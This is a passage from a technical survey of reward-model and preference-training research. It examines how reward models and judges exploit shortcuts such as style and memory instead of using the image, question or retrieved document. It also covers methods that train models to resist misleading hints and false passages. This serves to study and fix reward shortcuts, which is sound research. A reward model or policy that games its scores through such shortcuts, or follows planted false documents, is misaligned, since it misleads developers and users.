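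Zou and colleagues tested general vision-language models as judges, rather than trained reward models, with and without the image. Without it, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on VL-RewardBench. None of the six judges lost more than about 4 points, and two did slightly better without the image on one benchmark. When the researchers rebalanced the pairs so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, accuracy with the image fell to around 55%. Most of the judges' preference for informative answers remained after the answers were matched for length.

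*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judges can fail to penalise a response that contradicts an image even when they perceive the image correctly.

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) got a very different result in *MJ1*. An untrained Qwen3-VL judge fell close to chance when they replaced the images with a grey square or with images from other examples. But half of their test was about image editing, where the responses are themselves images. Replacing those images removes what the judge has to compare, so the result is weak evidence about pairs of written answers.

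The best evidence on a trained reward model concerns VisualPRM-8B, which scores each step of a model's reasoning about an image. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) took correct chains of reasoning and replaced the true value in one visual claim with a false one that sounded as plausible. A judge that ignored the image should score the correct version higher at most half the time. VisualPRM scored it higher 85% of the time on average over four datasets, two of them very small.

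They also edited the image to make the false claim true and checked whether the verdict changed. The score is how often it changed, minus how often it changed after a harmless re-encoding of the image. VisualPRM scored 0.57, where 0 means no use of the image and 1 means full use. They warn that a low score does not necessarily mean the judge ignores the image, because it may not have noticed the edit. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision detected the false claim every time with the original image but scored 0.00 when the image was edited.

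VisualPRM detects calculation errors more reliably than errors about visual relations. *RelPRM* (Gui, Chen and Zhang, 2026) paired a correct step with an incorrect one for 100 questions. VisualPRM gave the correct step a higher score in 95% of pairs about a calculation but only 64% of pairs about a visual relation. In one geometry problem, wrongly calling a side "opposite" the marked angle instead of "adjacent" to it, an error visible only in the diagram, raised the score from 0.924 to 0.963, while changing a sum from 10 to 11, an error visible in the text, lowered it from 0.818 to 0.037.

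Their own reward model trains partly on one statement paired with two versions of an image, and learns to score the statement higher with the version that makes it true. A program checks that the edit changes the answer, as with the best rejected contexts. The reward model ranked 82% of the visual pairs and 97% of the calculation pairs correctly.

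## Reward models for text that score without the question

For a text reward model, the context is usually just the user's prompt, which researchers can easily delete or replace. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did both to reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. These models train on single solutions marked correct or incorrect, rather than on preference pairs, and their score estimates the probability that a solution is correct. They can still learn a similar shortcut, because correct and incorrect solutions can differ in how orderly and complete they look.

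### Deleting the question and swapping it

For each problem, a language model wrote several solutions and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues counted how often that solution was correct. They then repeated the selection without the question, and again with a question from another problem. An outcome reward model scores the finished solution, while a process reward model scores each step, and here the score of the last step counts for the whole solution. The figures are percentages of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks:

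| Reward model | Solutions per problem | Own question | No question | Wrong question | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, process | 16 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 64.4 |
| Skywork 7B, process | 16 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 24.8 |
| Llama 8B, process | 8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 24.8 |

(The paper gives 64.7 for the Skywork 7B model with a wrong question, but its four benchmark scores average 64.5.)

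Without the question, the reward models kept between 71% and 93% of the benefit of selection. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the smaller Skywork model picked three more correct solutions without the question than with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent, and that people have overstated the role of understanding the problem.

The wrong-question column, however, shows that the Llama models and the larger Skywork model clearly use a question when they receive one. With the wrong question, the Llama outcome model did no better than no selection. If it ignored the question, it would have given each solution the same score whatever the question, picked the same solutions and still reached 35.2. The evidence is weaker for the smaller Skywork model, partly because the generator in the Skywork experiments was a strong mathematics model that left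 little room for selection to help.

A reward model can use the question and still do nearly as well without it, probably because solutions repeat their questions. If a solution begins "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5", the model can check the subtraction without seeing the original problem. It would miss only mistakes in reading the problem, such as using 12 where the question had 15. Removing the question therefore measures only what the question adds to the information in the solution, so a small drop in performance does not prove that the model ignores the question.

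The drop from deleting the question isn't always small. For the Llama outcome model, it lowered the result to 32.2, the same as deleting the first half of the solution. Deleting the second half lowered it to 32.6.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in each question with random ones. This changed the scores more than deleting the question did, and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it changed them more than any other edit to the question. A reward model that carefully checks solutions against the question should give a correct solution a lower score after this edit, because the solution no longer fits. But they report only the size of the changes, so we can't tell whether the scores of correct solutions fell.

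### What Poolwise measures

Newer evidence covers general-purpose reward models. Developers use these to pick the best response to a prompt, but also to filter training data, which means comparing responses to different prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tests this second use. It pools the responses to many prompts, keeps the 30% that a reward model scores highest, and reports their average human rating. The main pool has four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. For six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average rating of the kept responses ranged from 3.20 to 3.33. Random selection would give 2.83 and perfect selection 3.73.

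In a separate check, they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction. For each prompt, they averaged each model's scores and the human ratings over the four responses, then correlated the two averages across prompts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts and from −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic instruction.

This loss of nearly all agreement with people was measured only on the averages. Suppose a user asks for today's weather in Oslo and all four responses invent a forecast, so people rate all four poorly. A reward model that receives the prompt can score the whole group low, but one that receives only "Please respond" has no reason to mark down four fluent forecasts. The correlation would collapse even if the model still ranked the four forecasts in the same order. The result therefore shows that the models use the prompt to judge the overall quality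 of a group of responses, but it does not measure how well they rank responses to one prompt.

Preference training does not directly teach this skill, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, but three of the six models were trained on preference pairs. To test whether the level of the scores was useful, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt from each score. This did not change how responses to the same prompt ranked, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was trained on pairs.

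In a training experiment that used ratings instead of preferences, small models required to match each prompt's average rating selected better responses from a pool than models trained without this requirement (3.35 against 3.23 for the larger size). But they ranked responses within a prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%). Anyone choosing between the models by within-prompt accuracy, which most benchmarks report, would therefore have chosen the worse filter.

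A swap test gives more direct evidence that reward models use the prompt. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, each of the six models scored every response with its original prompt and with four random prompts. The original prompt gave the highest score in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. When the researchers replaced the responses with one fixed reply, the original prompt scored highest no more often than chance, so the advantage comes from the match between prompt and response, not from the prompt alone.

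As with any random swap, though, a reward model can pass this test just by recognising the topic. This helps little in choosing between two responses to the same prompt, because both are usually on topic and so both score higher. The researchers also swapped in related prompts that asked for something else, which are harder to tell apart from the originals. The average penalty was smaller, at 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations of a model's scores, compared with 1.1 to 3.7 for random prompts.

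The type of label seems to affect how much a reward model depends on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the HelpSteer2 pairs, using either ratings of the individual responses or Bradley-Terry training on preferences. A wrong prompt lowered the model's scores by about 2.8 standard deviations after training on ratings, but by only 2.0 after Bradley-Terry training. One explanation is that two low ratings show that both responses fail the prompt, while a preference only records which one is better. Replacing the ratings with 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one also reduced the drop to about 2.0, which fits this explanation. However, the rating and Bradley-Terry runs used different training settings, which may account for part of the gap between them.

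### One request, four styles

A harder test is whether the prompt can change which of two good, on-topic responses scores higher. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark for this, built from 1,097 requests, each with four responses in different styles. For a request to define armed robbery, one response is terse and highly formal, while another is long and casual. A language model then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

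Each response is the right one for exactly one of the four prompts. A reward model that always preferred the same style would therefore rank 50% of the pairs correctly and pick the best of the four 25% of the time, so no response-only shortcut can raise its score. These are some of the results:

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four picked |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed ranking of the responses | 50% | 25% |
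| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |

This table includes the two highest scores among all 24 configurations. The same Skywork model gave a response's own prompt the highest score 99% of the time in the swap test, so it can distinguish a response's own prompt from others. Yet in 30% of pairs it gives the higher score to a response in a style the prompt did not call for. The last two rows compare an explicit reward model with the implicit reward of a DPO-tuned model from the same family. The implicit reward is much closer to ignoring the prompt, which is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that implicit rewards depend more on a response's particular words.

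Some of the errors may come from the benchmark, because language models wrote both the responses and the tailored prompts, and a reader might not always agree that the intended response is best. Zhou and Li had two other models review the material, with a third to settle disagreements, and inspected a fifth of it by hand, but the highest achievable score is probably still below 100%. The test also concerns style, and the mathematics and code responses all passed correctness checks, so a low score doesn't mean that a reward model would fail to detect a response that gets the facts of the question wrong.

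The benchmark also includes three wordings of every prompt, and the Skywork model ranked the four responses identically under all three in 58% of cases. A model that ignored the prompt entirely would do so in 100% of cases, so consistency is desirable only if the model is also accurate.

### When the prompt should make no difference

The same Skywork model's scores also change with parts of the prompt that should not matter. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of the person described, such as requests for cooking instructions from a black and a white user. They used 1,737 pairs that they judged should get the same answer. A language model answered each prompt 16 times, and the reward model scored each answer under both versions of the prompt. They kept only answers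 that their word-swapping rules left unchanged, so the reward model scored identical text under both prompts.

| Difference in score for the same answer | Answers to the white or male prompt | Answers to the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| White prompt minus black prompt | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Male prompt minus female prompt | +0.379 | +0.088 |

All four differences are positive, so the reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. Each row averages about 0.24, which is a constant bonus for the white or male prompt. This bonus cancels when the model compares two answers to the same prompt, as $\log Z$ does in DPO.

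The two figures in each row also differ, because answers score a little higher under the prompt that produced them. This own-prompt bonus is half the difference between the two figures, 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. If the scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, two answers that tie under the black prompt would split about 54 to 46 under the white prompt, in favour of the answer written for the white prompt. For gender, the split would be about 57 to 43.

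The full difference within a row is the same four-way contrast that measured correct use of the photograph in the bench example. It should be zero here, whereas it should be large in the bench example because the photograph determines the answer. A test that treats any change in the ranking as a sign of grounding would therefore count this fault as grounding.

The bonus is small, but training can amplify it. Demir and colleagues used the reward model to train a 4-billion-parameter language model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. The constant bonus doesn't affect these comparisons, but the own-prompt bonus rewards tailoring an answer to the person's race or gender. The language model's answers differed more between groups after training than before.

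Their best remedy scores both groups' answers under the same prompt, after swapping the words for race or gender, and penalises any difference between the average rewards. With $x$ and $x'$ as the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ as answers to them, and $\tau$ as the word swap, the penalty is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

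Each bracket compares rewards under one prompt, so the constant bonus cancels out. Of the four remedies tested, AI judges rated this one best at treating the groups alike, and its reward on other prompts was similar to that of ordinary training. But the bias still grew during reinforcement learning with all four remedies, only more slowly.

### Separating the prompt-free reward

Remedies for text reward models differ in how they decide that a pair is teaching a shortcut. Mao and colleagues use their split of the reward into prompt-related and prompt-free parts, and give priority in training to pairs with a small prompt-free gap. With $\Delta r(x')$ as the gap between the two responses under prompt $x'$, the prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ is the constant that satisfies

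$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x') - \Delta r_2\big)\big] = \tfrac12$$

The result depends on which prompts are averaged and how they are weighted. Suppose the chosen response leads by 3 points under its own prompt and trails by 1 under another. With equal weights, the prompt-free gap is 1 and the prompt-related gap is 2. But the method gives more weight to prompts likely to have produced the responses. If the original prompt gets 80% of the weight, the prompt-free gap rises to 2.2 and the prompt-related gap falls to 0.8, although the reward model hasn't changed. The split is therefore more informative when the average includes other prompts for which both responses would be plausible, like those in RMGAP.

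Giving low priority to pairs with a large prompt-free gap also reduces training on qualities that rarely depend on the prompt, such as harmlessness.

### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a response that addresses its prompt should contain enough information to recover what the prompt asked for. Their method, CARP, has three steps:

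1. Convert each prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding, taken from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B. Convert each response into a sparse list, in which only 192 features are active.
2. Train a linear decoder to predict the prompt's embedding from the response's features, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each. The four responses share the prompt's content but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to disregard style.
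3. Use the decoder's squared error $s$ as a score for each response, where lower is better, and add it to the preference loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_w - r_l + k\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and $k$ sets the strength of the new term. If the chosen response reconstructs the prompt better, $s_w - s_l$ is negative, and the reward model needs a wider margin to reach the same loss. Suppose the chosen response's reward is 1 point higher. The pair has a gradient weight of 0.27 when the new term is zero, 0.50 when it is −1, and 0.12 when it is +1. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the chosen response reflects the prompt more clearly.

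With the published settings, the term may work much more crudely, almost like a switch. For the larger model $k$ is 64,000, so an error difference of only 0.001 shifts the margin by 64 points. Differences of a few thousandths must be common, because Lu and colleagues turn the term off when the chosen response's error is more than 0.005 higher, and this affects about 7% of pairs. Pairs in which the chosen response reconstructs the prompt better therefore keep nearly full weight, and most of the others get almost no weight.

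The decoder is good at detecting padding and flattery. Its error was lower for the original response than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. But it did no better than chance, at 48.7%, at distinguishing chosen from rejected responses. Lu and colleagues see this as a strength, because the score adds information that the human labels don't contain. However, this also means the score can't be used to tell which of two ordinary responses answers the prompt better. A response that repeated the question might score well, and a false answer on the right topic could score as well as a true one.

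They trained two Gemma-2 models on 70,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. RRM, the method that adds mismatched responses labelled as ties, is included for comparison:

| Model and training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, ordinary | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| 9B, RRM | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
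| 9B, CARP | 94.7% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% |
| 2B, ordinary | 97.8% | 54.8% | 83.2% | 66.2% | 72.5% |
| 2B, RRM | 96.4% | 57.2% | 68.9% | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| 2B, CARP | 96.9% | 59.0% | 79.1% | 71.6% | 74.5% |

CARP improved the overall score of both models, mostly by raising their reasoning and hard chat scores. Safety scores fell in both. Lu and colleagues expected this because a refusal of a harmful request reflects the prompt less than a compliant answer does. Safety scores fell much further with RRM, which fits the earlier objection that its ties treat an abusive reply and a polite one as equally good.

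RewardBench uses ordinary pairs, so a model can do better on it without using the prompt more. In a smaller but more relevant experiment, Lu and colleagues compared a lengthened response with one of about the same length that drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary 9B model preferred the on-topic version exactly half the time and the CARP model 64.2% of the time, a modest improvement. Repeating the training with the error scores shuffled between pairs would show how much of the RewardBench gain depends on the prompts rather than on the unusual weighting.

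### Editing the chosen response

*DynaCF* looks for shortcuts by changing the response instead of the prompt. Fixed rules remove headings and bullet points from the chosen response, shorten it, make a confident tone neutral, or delete repetition. The edits should leave the content alone, and in mathematics and code they must keep every number. If $m$ is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one and $m_k$ is its lead after edit $k$, the sensitivity of the pair is

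$$s = \text{average of } |m - m_k| + \mu \times \text{share of edits that reverse the ranking}$$

where $\mu$ sets the penalty for a reversal. The pair's weight in the ordinary preference loss is then $\max(0.1,\ 1 - s)$.

Suppose a chosen response outscores the rejected one by 2.0 points, and its lead is 1.9 without bullet points and 1.7 after shortening. The average change is 0.2, so the pair keeps a weight of 0.8. In another pair, the chosen response leads by 0.8 but trails by 0.2 without its headings. That change of 1.0 is enough by itself to lower the weight to the minimum of 0.1.

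The weights work better when they are recalculated during training, because the model has few learned shortcuts to detect beforehand. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 69.0% with ordinary training on RM-Bench, a benchmark with easy and hard versions of its comparisons. It scored 66.4% when the weights were calculated once before training and 73.1% when they were recalculated throughout. Scoring the edited responses added about 12% to the computation needed for training.

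The gain came mainly from the hard comparisons, where surface cues are least reliable. Accuracy there rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model, which the cues had misled, still reached only about chance. The larger model's score on RewardBench 2 barely changed (67.9% to 68.0%).

Like the text-only twin used for image reward models, *DynaCF* reweights the training pairs without changing them. The twin can pick up any cue in the text, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas *DynaCF* covers only the cues in its rules and only in the chosen response. *DynaCF* also never changes the prompt, so a reward model trained with it could become less sensitive to headings and length while relying on some other feature of the response. Testing the trained models on RMGAP would show whether this happens,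 because a model that had replaced one response-only shortcut with another would still rank only half of the pairs correctly.

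## Preference training on retrieved documents

A text model's context often includes retrieved documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search component (the retriever) finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt, and a language model (the generator) writes the answer. This lets the model use recent or private information without retraining. But the model also learned many facts in training, and a document may contradict them. A model can therefore sometimes pick the better of two answers using only what it learned in training, without using the document.

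Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, found that such conflicts lowered the accuracy of three models by 9.7% to 29.9%. They distinguished errors in which the model keeps its remembered answer from errors in which it accepts the document but takes the wrong answer from it. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the two error rates were 16.4% and 7.1%, respectively. Prompts that told the model to rely on the document changed them to 9% and 14.1%, and a method that adjusts the model's choice of words changed them to 9% and 16.4%. In both cases the model kept its remembered answer less often but misread the document more often, so the total error rate stayed between 23% and 26%.

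### Context-DPO and its false documents

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used preference pairs to train models to follow documents. Its dataset, ConFiQA, starts from facts about well-known people and places, which models probably remember. GPT-4 wrote a passage containing each fact, and the researchers replaced the key name with a false one of the same type. In one passage, for example, the English footballer Bobby Moore is a citizen of the United States. The chosen response derives the false answer from the passage, and the rejected response derives the true answer from the real facts. Harder questions, such as who is head of state of Moore's country, require combining two to four facts, and the researchers altered one or all of them.

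The same sentence templates produce both responses, so writing style does not reveal the winner. On single-fact questions, the share of answers that followed the false passage rose sharply:

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on chosen responses only | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
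| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

The tuned models must be reading the passage, because the false answers are almost impossible to guess. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), without the passage, an untuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the expected false answer to only 1.3% of these questions.

Choosing between the two responses is much easier than producing the false answer, though, and DPO trains the model to choose. A model that remembers Moore's real citizenship can recognise the chosen response because it contradicts that fact. The chosen answer always contradicts common knowledge, so the rule "prefer the surprising answer" ranks every pair correctly without the passage.

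Bi and colleagues tested the models without documents on TruthfulQA, which measures resistance to common misconceptions, and no score changed by more than 2.2 points. The training therefore did not create a general preference for false statements. But every training prompt contained a passage, so a model could have learned that preference only for prompts with passages. The tests with documents all used altered facts too, and Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extensively validated the method on ordinary retrieval.

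The retest in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* suggests that the improvement is narrow. Context-DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score on single-fact ConFiQA questions from 49.0% to 76.7%. On SQuAD the score went from 46.0% to 45.8%, and on FaithEval, where the conflicts arise from chains of reasoning, from 53.1% to 53.7%. A model that had learned to rely on documents in general should have improved on these as well. The surprise rule could explain this, but so could simply learning ConFiQA's question and answer format. (On Qwen3-8B, Context-DPO changed almost nothing even on ConFiQA, so the tuning may barely have altered that model.)

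### Withholding documents and disabling retrieval heads

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *PA-RAG*, trained on documents that contain the true answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, they applied DPO in three stages:

1. For completeness, the prompt contains up to five documents that together cover every part of the answer, and the chosen response includes every part. To make the rejected response, they withheld some of the documents from the generator and kept its answer if it was incomplete.
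2. For resistance to noise, the prompt also contains four documents without the answer. The chosen response is the complete one from the first stage, and the rejected one is an incomplete answer that the generator wrote with the noisy documents present.
3. For citations, both responses share the same text up to a citation, and only the chosen one cites the right documents.

A response-only shortcut would help little on the citation pairs, because nobody can tell whether document 2 or document 4 supports a claim without reading them. The other pairs are more vulnerable because ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the chosen responses, with the correct answers as hints, while the generator wrote the rejected ones. Differences in style might therefore reveal which response was chosen. Fine-tuning the generator on ChatGPT-3.5's responses beforehand should have reduced these differences.

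The content of the responses also reveals which one was chosen. In the completeness pairs from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the chosen responses contain all the expected short answers, while the rejected ones contain only 9% of them. These answers are true, so a model that remembers them can identify the chosen response without using the retrieved documents. This shortcut is the reverse of the one in Context-DPO.

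Comparison with rejected responses helped. On ASQA, whose questions need several short answers, Llama-2-7B scored 38.0% after fine-tuning and 46.4% after the first two DPO stages. Fine-tuning on only the chosen responses from those stages lowered the score to 32.2%. The order also mattered, because training on noise without the completeness stage lowered the score to 25.9%. But most of the improvement in citations came before DPO. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of statements fully supported by their citations from 20.5% to 75.7%, and all three DPO stages together raised it only to 77.7%. All these scores come from prompts with documents, so they do not show how much of the improvement depends on reading the documents.

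A third method produces bad answers by disabling part of the model. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and researchers call the ones that mainly copy from the context *retrieval heads*. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that disabling more retrieval heads made long answers less faithful to the documents, while disabling random other heads had no significant effect. With 100 retrieval heads disabled, the model made errors similar to its usual ones.

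The paper's method, RHIO, trains a model on these answers without forming preference pairs. The model learns to write a faithful answer after one marker and an unfaithful answer after another. During generation, RHIO multiplies each possible next token's score under the faithful marker by 1.2 and subtracts 0.2 times its score under the unfaithful marker.

For Llama-2-13B, according to an automatic checker, the documents supported 74.4% of statements after fine-tuning on faithful answers alone, 80.4% after training with both markers, and 83.8% with the combined scores. The markers could partly stand for two writing styles, since the faithful answers came from an existing dataset and the unfaithful ones from a damaged model. But the checker compares each statement with the documents, so a change of style alone should not raise the score. Making fewer claims could raise it, and on one dataset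 the answers did cover fewer of the reference claims (42.8% against 47.7%), but human raters judged RHIO's answers more complete than the fine-tuned model's (3.8 against 3.2 out of 5).

### Four cells and four rules

A small test can separate reading from both shortcuts. It asks for Bobby Moore's citizenship with a true passage and with a false one, and compares the same two answers each time:

| | "United Kingdom" | "United States" |
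|---|---|---|
| True passage: he was British | Matches the passage | Conflicts with it |
| False passage: he was American | Conflicts with it | Matches the passage |

A model can choose one answer for each passage in four ways, and each corresponds to a simple rule:

| Rule | Choice with the true passage | Choice with the false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the passage | United Kingdom | United States |
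| Prefer the surprising answer | United States | United States |
| Answer from memory | United Kingdom | United Kingdom |
| Contradict the passage | United States | United Kingdom |

The last two rules are forms of blanket distrust. One ignores every document and the other rejects whatever a document states.

Training data with only one kind of passage always fits two of these rules. Context-DPO uses false passages and prefers "United States", which fits the first two. PA-RAG's completeness pairs use true documents and prefer the true answer, which fits the first and third. A developer who wants a model to resist misinformation might use false passages and prefer "United Kingdom", which fits the third and fourth.

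Suppose a model's implicit reward is 2 points higher for "United States" than for "United Kingdom", regardless of the passage. Its loss is 0.127 on a Context-DPO pair, where "United States" is the chosen answer, and 2.127 on a pair with a true passage, where "United Kingdom" is chosen. An equal mixture of the two gives an average loss of 1.127, which is worse than the 0.693 of a model with no preference. Mixing in true passages therefore removes the benefit of the surprise rule. Conditional preference objectives, which hold the answer fixed and change the passage, could also remove it.

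The surprise rule may do little damage when a true document only repeats the model's memorized answer, because the document then contains no surprising answer to copy. The rule would be riskier with a document that mentions several people or dates.

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) report results separately for true and false contexts. This amounts to the same check, with the true answer counted as correct in both rows. Neither study tested Context-DPO, so their results do not settle which rule it teaches.

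Once the true answer counts as correct, a model that ignores the document and always answers from memory gets both rows right, provided that it has memorized the answer. To detect such a model, the test needs questions that the model cannot answer without the document.

### Selective Context Preference Optimization

Sun and colleagues built MIST, a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each in four versions: with no hint, a misleading hint, a correct hint, and an irrelevant hint. One question is about the fuel cost of a return trip to a town 200 km away, at 6 litres per 100 km and $2 a litre. The correct answer is $48. The misleading hint is an "official key" that gives 24, the one-way cost. The correct hint is a key that gives 48, and the irrelevant hint is a key with a blank entry.

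Across 23 models, misleading hints lowered accuracy by an average of 17.1 points. GPT-5.5 changed 10.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its rate was 25.5% when the false answer appeared in a retrieved document and zero when it appeared as the user's own belief.

The training method, SCOPE, selects questions that the model answers incorrectly when given a misleading hint. That incorrect answer becomes the rejected response. The chosen response is a correct answer from the same model, usually written without any hint. SCOPE then uses the same pair with all four versions of the prompt, in equal proportions, and trains with the ordinary DPO loss.

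Sun and colleagues argue that the correct and irrelevant hints penalise blanket distrust during training. They do penalise contradicting every hint, but the chosen response is the same in all four versions, so a model that ignores the hints entirely still ranks every pair correctly. The wording may also provide a cue, because some answers that followed a misleading hint mention it, for instance by noting agreement with "the reference answer", while a response written without a hint has no hint to mention.

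The results with correct hints are therefore the most important ones:

| Model and training | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant hint | Correct answers lost to a misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 18.3% |
| Fine-tuned on chosen responses | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 92.8% | 17.4% |
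| DPO with misleading hints only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 19.1% |
| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untuned | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Fine-tuned on chosen responses | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| DPO with misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 23.3% |
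| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 20.6% |

A model that ignored hints would score the same with a correct hint as with none. Untuned Llama got 305 questions wrong without a hint and 90 fewer (30%) with a correct one. After SCOPE, it got 280 wrong without a hint and 80 fewer (29%) with a correct one. For Qwen, the reduction was 65% before SCOPE and 62% after. The tuned models used correct hints about as much as before, even though the training pairs did not require it. Perhaps 300 training steps were too few to remove a behaviour that the loss did not penalise.

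After DPO with only misleading hints, Llama's accuracy was 70.9% without a hint and 56.4% with a correct one. The model had evidently learned to contradict the hints, since ignoring them would have left its accuracy at about 70.9%. The same training did not have this effect on Qwen, whose accuracy rose from 91.7% without a hint to 95.4% with a correct one.

SCOPE's advantage over simpler methods is modest. On Qwen, a prompt warning that outside information may be unreliable worked almost as well against misleading hints (80.2%, compared with 80.7% for SCOPE), though it lowered the score by about 2 points when there was no hint. Each trained model comes from a single run, so differences this small could be chance. On an outside test of flattery, Qwen agreed with users' mistaken beliefs 18% of the time both with and without SCOPE. When retrieved documents contained false answers, SCOPE reduced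 the share of correct answers Qwen lost from 52.0% to 24.7%.

Unlike most retrieved documents, the hints in MIST state an answer without evidence. The correct and misleading hints also match in style, source and confidence, so a model can tell them apart only by solving the problem itself. The best strategy is to use a hint only when the model cannot find the answer alone.

### When to believe a document

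Huang, Chen and colleagues tested a similar strategy with fuller documents. They paired each question with a true document and a false one. The false documents included Reddit posts in which people had made factual mistakes. With an ordinary prompt, the models' answers followed nearly every document, whether true or false. GPT-4o mini answered 80.7% of the Reddit questions correctly without a document, but only 12.5% with a false one.

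CR-DPO trains a model on pairs of its own explanations. When the model's remembered answer is wrong, it is given a true document, told that the document is right, and asked to explain why. This explanation is the chosen response. The model is then told that the document is wrong, and its explanation of why is the rejected response. When the remembered answer is right, the chosen explanation defends that answer against the document.

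This design avoids the rules in the four-cell test better than the others do. Always siding with the document fails on one type of pair and always siding with memory fails on the other. A phrase such as "the document is misleading" also appears in chosen responses for one type and in rejected responses for the other. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy on five of the six datasets, including FreshQA, which has many questions about recent facts:

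| Dataset | No document | True document, ordinary prompt | True document, CR-DPO | False document, ordinary prompt | False document, CR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 76.7% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 9.7% | 71.6% |
| TriviaQA | 69.7% | 96.0% | 85.3% | 12.0% | 61.0% |
| PopQA | 43.0% | 98.3% | 89.3% | 14.3% | 42.7% |
| FreshQA | 32.7% | 91.3% | 70.0% | 2.7% | 29.3% |
| ClashEval | 19.3% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 10.7% | 13.3% |

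The tuned model became much harder to mislead where its memory was good, and it still relied on the documents on ClashEval, where its memory was poor. The worst result was on FreshQA, where accuracy with a true document fell by 21 points. FreshQA tests recent facts, which are a main reason for using retrieval.

Average accuracy across true and false documents and all six datasets rose from 51.0% to 62.4%. A model that ignored every document would score 47.4%. The ceiling is about 73.7%, because a false document cannot help with a question the model does not know the answer to. Prompting GPT-4o to weigh its own knowledge against the document produced a larger gain without training, raising its average by 24.2 points.

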